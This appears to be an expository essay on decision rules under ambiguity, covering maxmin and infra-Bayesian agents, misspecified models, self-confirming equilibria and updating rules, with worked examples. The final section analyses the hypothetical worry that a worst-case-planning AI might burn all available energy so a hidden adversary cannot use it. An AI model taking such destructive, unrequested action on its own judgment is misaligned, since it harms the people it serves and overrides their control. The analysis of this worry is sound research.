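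Kosoy and Pathak also show that an adversary can have many options but no way to change the learner's expected reward. An ordinary bandit problem, in which each arm has a fixed average reward, is a special case of their setting. The adversary may pick any distribution with the right average for the chosen arm, so the learner's expected reward is the same whichever it picks. In other cases the adversary could reduce the reward but may never use some of its options. The learner then cannot find out exactly what the adversary is allowed to do, but Kosoy and Pathak point out that the learner doesn't need to, because unused options cannot reduce its reward.

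Only one of the applications that Appel and Kosoy suggest involves opponents. A household robot can predict how objects move, but not how the people around it will behave. A self-driving car must handle uncertainty about other drivers' habits and about what may come into range of its sensors. A system that manages investments does face opponents, since other traders may study its past behaviour and try to profit at its expense, but some of its uncertainty comes from events such as a technological breakthrough. The designer could use the same worst-case minimum for the people in the house and for the traders, although only the traders want the system to lose.

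## Can an agent built on a worst-case rule come to believe falsely that the world is hostile?

A household robot that prepares for the worst its owners might do could end up treating them as opponents, but the minimum in its decision rule is not a belief that they are hostile. If the robot comes to believe this, the belief must come from something else, such as a designer who uses the worst case as a prediction, a gap in the robot's hypotheses, a lack of experience with people, or a bad rule for learning from evidence.

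### Reading the worst case as a forecast

Suppose a shop's software decides each morning whether to stock a stall with umbrellas or ice cream. Umbrellas earn 1 if it rains and nothing if it stays dry, and ice cream earns 1 if it stays dry and nothing if it rains. The software treats any chance of rain from 30 to 70 per cent as possible. The worst case is a 30 per cent chance of rain for umbrellas and a 70 per cent chance for ice cream, so the software values both at 0.3 and alternates between them.

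A programmer who needs a weather forecast might find these worst-case numbers in the software and publish them. The shop would then forecast a 30 per cent chance of rain on days it sells umbrellas and a 70 per cent chance on days it sells ice cream, although what it sells doesn't affect the weather. If it filled half the stall with umbrellas and half with ice cream, it would earn 0.5 in any weather. Every probability of rain in the set would then be a worst case, so the programmer would have no single number to publish.

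Forecasts are well calibrated if it rains on 30 per cent of the days with a 30 per cent forecast, 70 per cent of the days with a 70 per cent forecast, and so on. If the true chance of rain is the same every day, the shop's two forecasts cannot both pass this test. When the forecast is *q* and the true chance is *p*, the expected squared error is

$$p(1-p)+(q-p)^2$$

If the true chance is 50 per cent, each of the shop's forecasts has an expected error of 0.29, while a forecast of 50 per cent would have an expected error of 0.25.

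Publishing the worst case isn't even cautious, because a worst case for one decision can be a best case for another. Suppose the staff must decide whether to cover some furniture outside. Covering it costs 0.4, and rain would do damage worth 1 to uncovered furniture. On an umbrella day they read that the chance of rain is 30 per cent, expect damage of 0.3, and leave the furniture uncovered. But a dry day is bad for selling umbrellas and good for uncovered furniture, so if they had applied the worst-case rule to the furniture, they would have used a 70 per cent chance and covered it.

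So far the software has no false belief about the weather, because the true chance is inside its set. The programmer is the one who is mistaken, as is anyone who takes the 0.73 probability of tails in the robust-control example for an opinion about the coin. But the software would acquire a false belief if it saved the worst case as its new best estimate. For example, software for a shop that sells only umbrellas might each day consider chances of rain within 20 points of its saved estimate. Starting from 50 per cent, the estimate would fall to 30, then 10, then 0, whatever the weather. The software would then be certain of drought only because it had stored a precaution as if it were data.

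### A set that leaves out the truth

An agent, even an ordinary Bayesian, can also have a false belief because none of its models is correct. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, gives an example in which an agent can bet on heads, bet on tails or stay out. A correct bet earns 1, a wrong one loses 1, and staying out earns 0. The true probability of heads is 0.6, but the agent considers only two models, in which it is 0.9 and 0.4, and initially thinks them equally likely.

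The relative entropy from the truth is 0.08 for the 0.4 model and 0.31 for the 0.9 model, so the evidence favours the 0.4 model. After 20 tosses with 12 heads, the agent thinks the 0.4 model is about 100 times as likely as the other. The agent has no set of priors and never takes a minimum, yet this belief leads it to bet on tails and lose an average of 0.2 per toss, when it could have lost nothing by not betting.

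A gap of this kind can lead an agent to believe falsely that it has an enemy. Suppose an agent guesses a series of bits and is right only 35 per cent of the time, because a faulty sensor gives it stale information. It has two models. In one, nobody interferes and half its guesses are right. In the other, an opponent sees its guesses and lets only a quarter of them be right. After 200 guesses, 70 of them right, a Bayesian agent that started with equal probabilities considers an opponent about 66 times as likely as no opponent. It sincerely but falsely believes that an opponent is responding to its guesses. The remedy is to add a model with a faulty sensor, since changing the decision rule would not change the belief.

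Engineers face the same problem when they learn a model of a system in order to control it. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (2026) concerns controllers for linear systems with random noise and a quadratic cost. If the engineer's class of models leaves out the true parameter, the estimate settles on whichever parameter in the class makes the data most likely, given how the controller explored. The remaining error may lie in a direction that strongly affects the cost, and the controller then performs badly however much data it has.

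Lanzani's main interest is in an agent that knows its models may all be wrong. It gives each model *q* a probability *μ(q)* and scores an act by averaging the robust-control values:

$$V(f)=\sum_q \mu(q)\,\min_{P}\Big[E_P[u(f)]+\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|q)\Big]$$

Here 1/*λ* replaces Hansen and Sargent's *θ*, so a larger *λ* means more concern about errors in the model. Their *θ* is fixed, but Lanzani's agent sets *λ* by how badly the models have explained the past *t* observations:

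$$\lambda_t=\frac{1}{c\,t}\,\log\frac{\text{likelihood of the data under the best unrestricted model}}{\text{likelihood of the data under the agent's best model}}$$

*c* determines how strongly the agent reacts. In the coin example, *λ* settles at about 0.08/*c*. The agent gives up its losing bet on tails if *λ* is above log 1.5, which means *c* must be below 0.2. If one of the models is correct, the ratio inside the logarithm stays modest while *t* grows, so the agent's concern fades and it ends up trusting that model.

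The agent's concern depends on how well its models fit what it observes, not on its payoffs. An agent that won far more often than any of its models predicted would also become more cautious. That makes sense as a response to not understanding the situation, but it would be strange if the concern were a suspicion that someone was working against the agent.

Lanzani also considers agents that react too little or too much when their models fit badly. A lenient agent attributes most of the misfit to chance and keeps acting as if its closest model were true. A demanding agent treats early failures of its models as a statistician would treat persistent ones. If its behaviour settles down, it ends up using maxmin over every distribution that its models do not rule out completely. For the coin, this includes every possible bias, so the agent values both bets at −1 and stays out. It then acts exactly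 as if an opponent controlled the coin, but it does so because its models fitted badly, and it has seen no evidence of an opponent. Staying out is also a better choice than the one the trusting Bayesian made.

Some evidence suggests that people separate what they believe from how far they rely on it. Lanzani cites work by Rees-Jones and Taubinsky on how people deal with complicated tax schedules. About 40 per cent had beliefs that matched a simple linear version of the schedule, but 20 per cent fewer acted on it. People who doubt their simplified model would behave this way, though the finding doesn't show that doubt was the reason.

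### Caution that prevents learning

An agent whose set contains the truth can still do badly forever if it never collects the evidence it needs. Suppose a safe option gives a reward of 0.5 per round, while a new one gives either 0.3 every time or 0.7 every time, and a single try would reveal which. Over *T* rounds, the agent can either stay with the safe option or try the new one once and then stick with whichever is better.

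| Plan | Total if the new option pays 0.3 | Total if it pays 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| always take the safe option | 0.5*T* | 0.5*T* |
| try the new option once | 0.5*T* − 0.2 | 0.7*T* |

If the agent puts both possibilities in one set and judges each plan by its worst case, it compares 0.5*T* with 0.5*T* − 0.2 and never tries the new option, no matter how many rounds are left. It does consider trying the option once and using what it learns, but in that plan's worst case there is nothing worth learning.

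Suppose the agent treats the two possibilities as separate hypotheses with equal weight, as an infra-Bayesian agent could. Trying the option once scores 0.6*T* − 0.1, which is higher than 0.5*T* if there are at least two rounds. With many rounds, the average approaches 0.6 per round. If the payoffs are random, so that 0.3 and 0.7 are chances of winning 1, the agent needs a longer trial. With 25 tries, it will misjudge the option less than 2 per cent of the time, and over 1,000 rounds it can still expect about 0.59 per round.

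A patient agent will explore even if it thinks success unlikely. With weight *w* on the better possibility, one try is worthwhile when

$$T>\frac{1-w}{w}$$

so a weight of 1 per cent is enough if the agent has at least 100 rounds. Minimising regret in Savage's sense also leads to a try, because never trying could cost 0.2*T* and trying once can cost only 0.2. Worst-case reasoning therefore doesn't have to prevent exploration. It does so here because the designer put both possibilities into one set and measured the worst case by total payoff.

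If the new option really pays 0.7, the agent that never tries it loses 0.2 per round. But it has no false belief, since it always counted 0.7 as possible. An agent convinced that the option pays 0.3 would make the same choices and never discover its mistake. If both agents watched someone else use the option and earn 0.7, both would switch to it, but only the second would be correcting a false belief.

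Economists call the stable version of this problem a self-confirming equilibrium. All players do the best they can given their beliefs, and their beliefs fit everything they observe, but they may be wrong about what would happen if they acted differently. Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues added ambiguity aversion to this idea in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty* (2015), which begins with an Italian proverb about people who leave the old road for a new one, knowing what they leave but not what they will find.

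In the main example, a large population of players repeatedly meets a population of opponents. A player can take an outside option, which pays a little over 1, or enter one of two games in which both sides choose heads or tails. The player sees only his own payoff.

| Choice | Lowest payoff | Average payoff if opponents name heads half the time |
|---|---|---|
| outside option | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| low-stakes game | 1 | 1.5 |
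| high-stakes game | 0 | 2 |

The outside option pays 1.25 here, but it could pay anything between 1 and 1.5. Players with a single prior all end up in the high-stakes game, because at least one of heads and tails has an expected payoff of 2 or more there, whatever they believe about the opponents. Maxmin players who have always taken the outside option know nothing about the opponents, so they consider every pattern of play possible. They compare 1.25 with minimum payoffs of 1 in the low-stakes game and 0 in the high-stakes game, and they keep taking the outside option. Maxmin players who have spent a long time in the low-stakes game know that it pays 1.5 on average but know nothing about the high-stakes game, so they stay too.

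The more averse players are to ambiguity, the more patterns of behaviour can be self-confirming, provided players observe their own payoffs. Experience removes a player's uncertainty about the strategy they use. The alternative strategies remain uncertain, so greater aversion to ambiguity makes them look worse.

A second example from the same paper comes close to a shared delusion. Two players decide separately whether to stop or continue. A player who stops always gets 1. A player who continues gets 2 if the other stops, but if both continue, each names heads or tails, and one wins 4 while the other gets nothing. If everyone stops, each player could get 2 by continuing. But players who stop learn nothing about what the others do, so under maxmin they all keep stopping for fear of getting nothing. Players with a less extreme aversion can also stop if they believe that the others all name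 heads or all name tails and think the two cases equally likely. That belief is false, since the others name neither, but nothing the players see contradicts it. The maxmin players have no such false belief, because everyone stopping is one of the possibilities they consider.

Two changes would remove the trap. Battigalli and colleagues show that if players learned the same things whichever strategy they chose, for example from a public record of all payoffs, ambiguity aversion would make no difference in the long run, and everyone would play a best reply to what the others actually do. Players could also commit to a coin toss. In the main example, letting a fair coin choose heads or tails in the high-stakes game guarantees an average payoff of 2, but the player has to be able to bind himself to the result, for the same reason as in Raiffa's argument about the urn.

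These players care only about the current round. Patience helps in some cases but not all. Battigalli, Francetich and colleagues (2019), in *Learning and self-confirming long-run biases*, studied a decision maker who plans ahead and can experiment deliberately. They found that ambiguity aversion tends to discourage experiments and makes the decision maker more likely to get stuck in what they call "certainty traps", where a familiar action is not the best one. In the example with payoffs of 0.3 and 0.7, an agent can get stuck this way however many rounds it has left.

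### Sets that never narrow

Gathering evidence doesn't help if the set is so wide that no evidence can change it. Philosophers call this belief inertia. Elkin (2017), in *Imprecise Probability in Epistemology*, discusses an argument by Rinard that fits the present question well. Imagine a machine that either works normally, in which case it always starts, or is under the control of a saboteur who lets it start only one time in ten. If *p* is the prior probability that there is no saboteur, then after *n* successful starts in a row Bayes' rule gives

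$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)/10^{n}}$$

| Prior probability of no saboteur | After one success | After three successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

An agent whose set of priors that there is no saboteur runs from 0.01 to 0.99 learns quickly. After three successes, its lowest probability has risen to 0.91. But if the set runs from 0 to 1, it still does after a million successes, because a prior of 0 or 1 never changes. Removing only those two end points wouldn't help, since the set would still contain priors so close to 0 that a million successes would hardly change them.

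The agent with the full set of priors will therefore keep guarding against the saboteur as carefully as on the first day. It doesn't believe he exists, because its set also contains the prior that gives his existence zero probability. It errs by still treating his existence as an open possibility after the evidence has nearly ruled it out.

The same thing can happen with Ellsberg's urn. Suppose a maxmin agent starts with 61 priors, each certain of a different number of black balls from 0 to 60. It draws 90 times with replacement and gets 30 balls of each colour. This rules out only the priors with no black balls or no yellow ones. The prior with one black ball remains, although it makes these results more than 10³⁵ times less likely than an even split of black and yellow does. If the agent updates each prior separately and keeps all that remain, it still values a bet on black at 1/90. Ellsberg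 expected such draws to narrow the set of distributions that look reasonable, but that requires a rule for dropping priors that have become unreasonable.

Philosophers disagree about what to change. Benétreau-Dupin would not allow a set that runs from 0 to 1. Elkin thinks this set is the right way to represent complete ignorance and would instead change how it is updated. The agent would remove priors that new evidence makes implausible and add others that the evidence makes plausible. Someone who knows nothing about a coin and then learns that it is fair would replace the whole set with a probability of 1/2. Elkin admits that there is no precise rule yet for choosing the replacements. This gap is serious in the case of the machine, because nobody tells the agent the answer and it has to decide how many successes are enough.

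### What updating does to the set

An agent can discard unreasonable priors by keeping only those that gave the evidence the highest probability, then updating them by Bayes' rule. *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs* (Cheng, 2021) compares this rule with updating every prior and proposes a family of rules between the two.

An agent that keeps only the likeliest priors can form a false belief after a single draw. Suppose it considers every composition of Ellsberg's urn possible, bets on black, and draws a yellow ball. The likeliest composition is now 60 yellow balls and no black ones, so the agent discards all the others and becomes certain that it could never have won. If the urn holds 30 balls of each colour, this belief is false. An agent that reconsiders the original set after every draw will recover once it draws a black ball, since one yellow and one black ball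 make an even split the likeliest. An agent that has deleted the other compositions cannot return to them, and it would have considered that black ball impossible.

Cheng's rules mix the original set with the likeliest priors before updating. A number *α* between 0 and 1 measures how willing the agent is to discard priors. One of Cheng's examples, restated for an urn, has three priors (and all mixtures of them):

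| Prior | Black | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A* | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| *B* | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| *C* | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The agent learns that the ball is not red and values a bet on black. If it updates every prior, the worst case is *B*, and the bet is worth 0. If it keeps only the likeliest prior, it keeps *C*, because the news had a probability of 2/3 under *C* and 1/2 under *B*, and the bet is worth 1/2. In between, the bet is worth 2*α*/(3 + *α*), so an agent with *α* = 0.6 values it at 1/3. How threatening the urn looks after the same news therefore depends on *α*, which describes how the agent learns.

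Both extreme rules can also make an agent abandon its own plan. In the bet on Ellsberg's urn where yellow wins in any case, a maxmin agent that updated every prior planned to add black as the second winning color, but switched to red on hearing that the ball was not yellow. An agent that keeps only the likeliest priors switches from red to black in the bet where yellow loses. "Not yellow" is most probable if the urn holds 60 black balls, so after hearing it this agent chooses black in both bets.

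Infra-Bayesian updating avoids both reversals by keeping a record of what the agent would have received if events had gone differently. Let *E* be what the agent has learned and *g* the act that determines its payoff if *E* is false. For each prior *P*, the agent keeps the probabilities of the states in *E* as they were, without scaling them up to add to 1, and stores the constant

$$b_P=\sum_{s\notin E}P(s)\,u(g(s))$$

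It then ranks acts by

$$\min_{P\in C}\Big[\sum_{s\in E}P(s)\,u(f(s))+b_P\Big]$$

Suppose the urn holds *b* black balls and yellow would have won. After hearing that the ball isn't yellow, the agent scores black at *b*/90 + (60 − *b*)/90, which is 2/3 for every *b*. It scores red at 30/90 + (60 − *b*)/90, which can be as low as 1/3, so it sticks with black. If yellow would have lost, the (60 − *b*)/90 term drops out of both scores. Black's score can then be as low as 0, while red's is always 1/3, so the agent chooses red.

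| | Choice if yellow would have won | Choice if yellow would have lost |
|---|---|---|
| plan before the draw | black | red |
| update every prior | red | red |
| keep only the likeliest priors | black | black |
| infra-Bayesian updating | black | red |

The infra-Bayesian agent has no reason to pay to avoid the announcement, since hearing it never leads the agent to a choice it would have rejected in advance. The drawback is that its ranking of red and black depends on a payoff it can no longer receive. Cheng rules out this dependence by assuming consequentialism, on which payoffs outside the event that has occurred are irrelevant. Many people find that assumption natural. If we read the agent's worst case as its opinion of the urn, two agents with the same evidence would have different opinions because one of them used to hold a ticket on yellow.

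Gilboa and Schmeidler, who proposed the rule of keeping the likeliest priors in 1993, suggested a related interpretation, in which the agent evaluates an act as though it would have received the best possible outcome if the event had not occurred. They called this pessimistic because the agent always feels that it has just missed the best prize. Cheng shows that the best outcome isn't always good enough for this interpretation to hold. In the example with three priors, the agent has to imagine that red would have paid at least 2, when the bet on black pays only 1. Either way, the pessimism is disappointment over an outcome that didn't occur and doesn't involve believing that anyone caused the agent to miss it.

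### Burning energy so that Murphy cannot use it

Readers of the infra-Bayesian posts have worried that an agent that plans for the worst might act as if a hidden superintelligence wanted it to fail. Since even a superintelligence needs energy, the agent might burn all the energy it can find so that the enemy can't use it. It would be destructive even if no enemy existed.

If a hypothesis set no limits on Murphy, the agent would have no reason to burn anything. The worry arises only if the agent has a more specific hypothesis, on which the possible harm grows with the available energy. Suppose the agent also has an ordinary hypothesis on which energy is useful, and that its worst-case utilities are as follows.

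| | Harm can grow with available energy | Ordinary world |
|---|---|---|
| burn the energy | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| leave it alone | 0 | 1 |

With weight *w* on the hostile hypothesis, burning has the higher score when

$$0.5\,w+0.8\,(1-w)>1-w$$

which means that *w* is above 2/7, or about 29 per cent. An agent that gives the hostile hypothesis a weight of 10 per cent leaves the energy alone, with a score of 0.9 against 0.77. A sensible agent would probably have other options as well, such as acting normally and burning the energy only if there were signs of an attack.

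An ordinary Bayesian who gave a probability of 2/7 to a real enemy, and expected the same payoffs, would be indifferent at the same point as this agent, but that match doesn't establish that *w* is the agent's degree of belief that the world is hostile. The threshold also depends on the stakes, as it would for the Bayesian. If burning energy gained 1,000 on the hostile hypothesis instead of 0.5, a weight of about 1 in 5,000 would be enough. An agent that burned energy in that case might think hostility extremely unlikely but be unwilling to risk it. Readers compared this to Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a stranger extracts money by promising an enormous reward that is almost certainly a lie. Limiting how large utilities can be would keep the threshold from falling indefinitely, for this agent and for an ordinary Bayesian.

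The hostile hypothesis is a set of environments, some of which contain plenty of energy and no harm. As with other infra-Bayesian hypotheses, its weight represents the agent's belief about what limits the world has, not about what happens within those limits.

Evidence brings out the difference. Suppose a year passes before the agent has to decide, and Murphy could strike during that year on the hostile hypothesis but never on the ordinary one. A strike would end matters and leave the agent with a utility of *g*. If the year is quiet, the agent faces the same choice as before. Looking ahead from the start, it should plan to burn the energy after a quiet year if

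$$w\,\min(g,\,0.5)>0.2\,(1-w)$$

If *g* is 0.5 or more, Murphy does at least as well by waiting, and the threshold is still 2/7. If *g* is 0.1, the threshold rises to 2/3. If *g* is 0, the agent should not burn the energy unless it is certain of the hostile hypothesis, and even then it would be indifferent, because Murphy could already have caused the worst outcome in the first year and no later plan can raise the minimum.

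The infra-Bayesian agent that reaches the end of the quiet year follows this plan, because its updating rule keeps a record of *g*. If a Bayesian had given the existence of an enemy a probability of 2/7, and given such an enemy a one-half chance of striking in the first year, a quiet year would lower her probability that the enemy exists to 1/6, however much damage a strike would have done. The infra-Bayesian agent's decision after a quiet year does depend on that damage, whereas a belief that an enemy exists should not.
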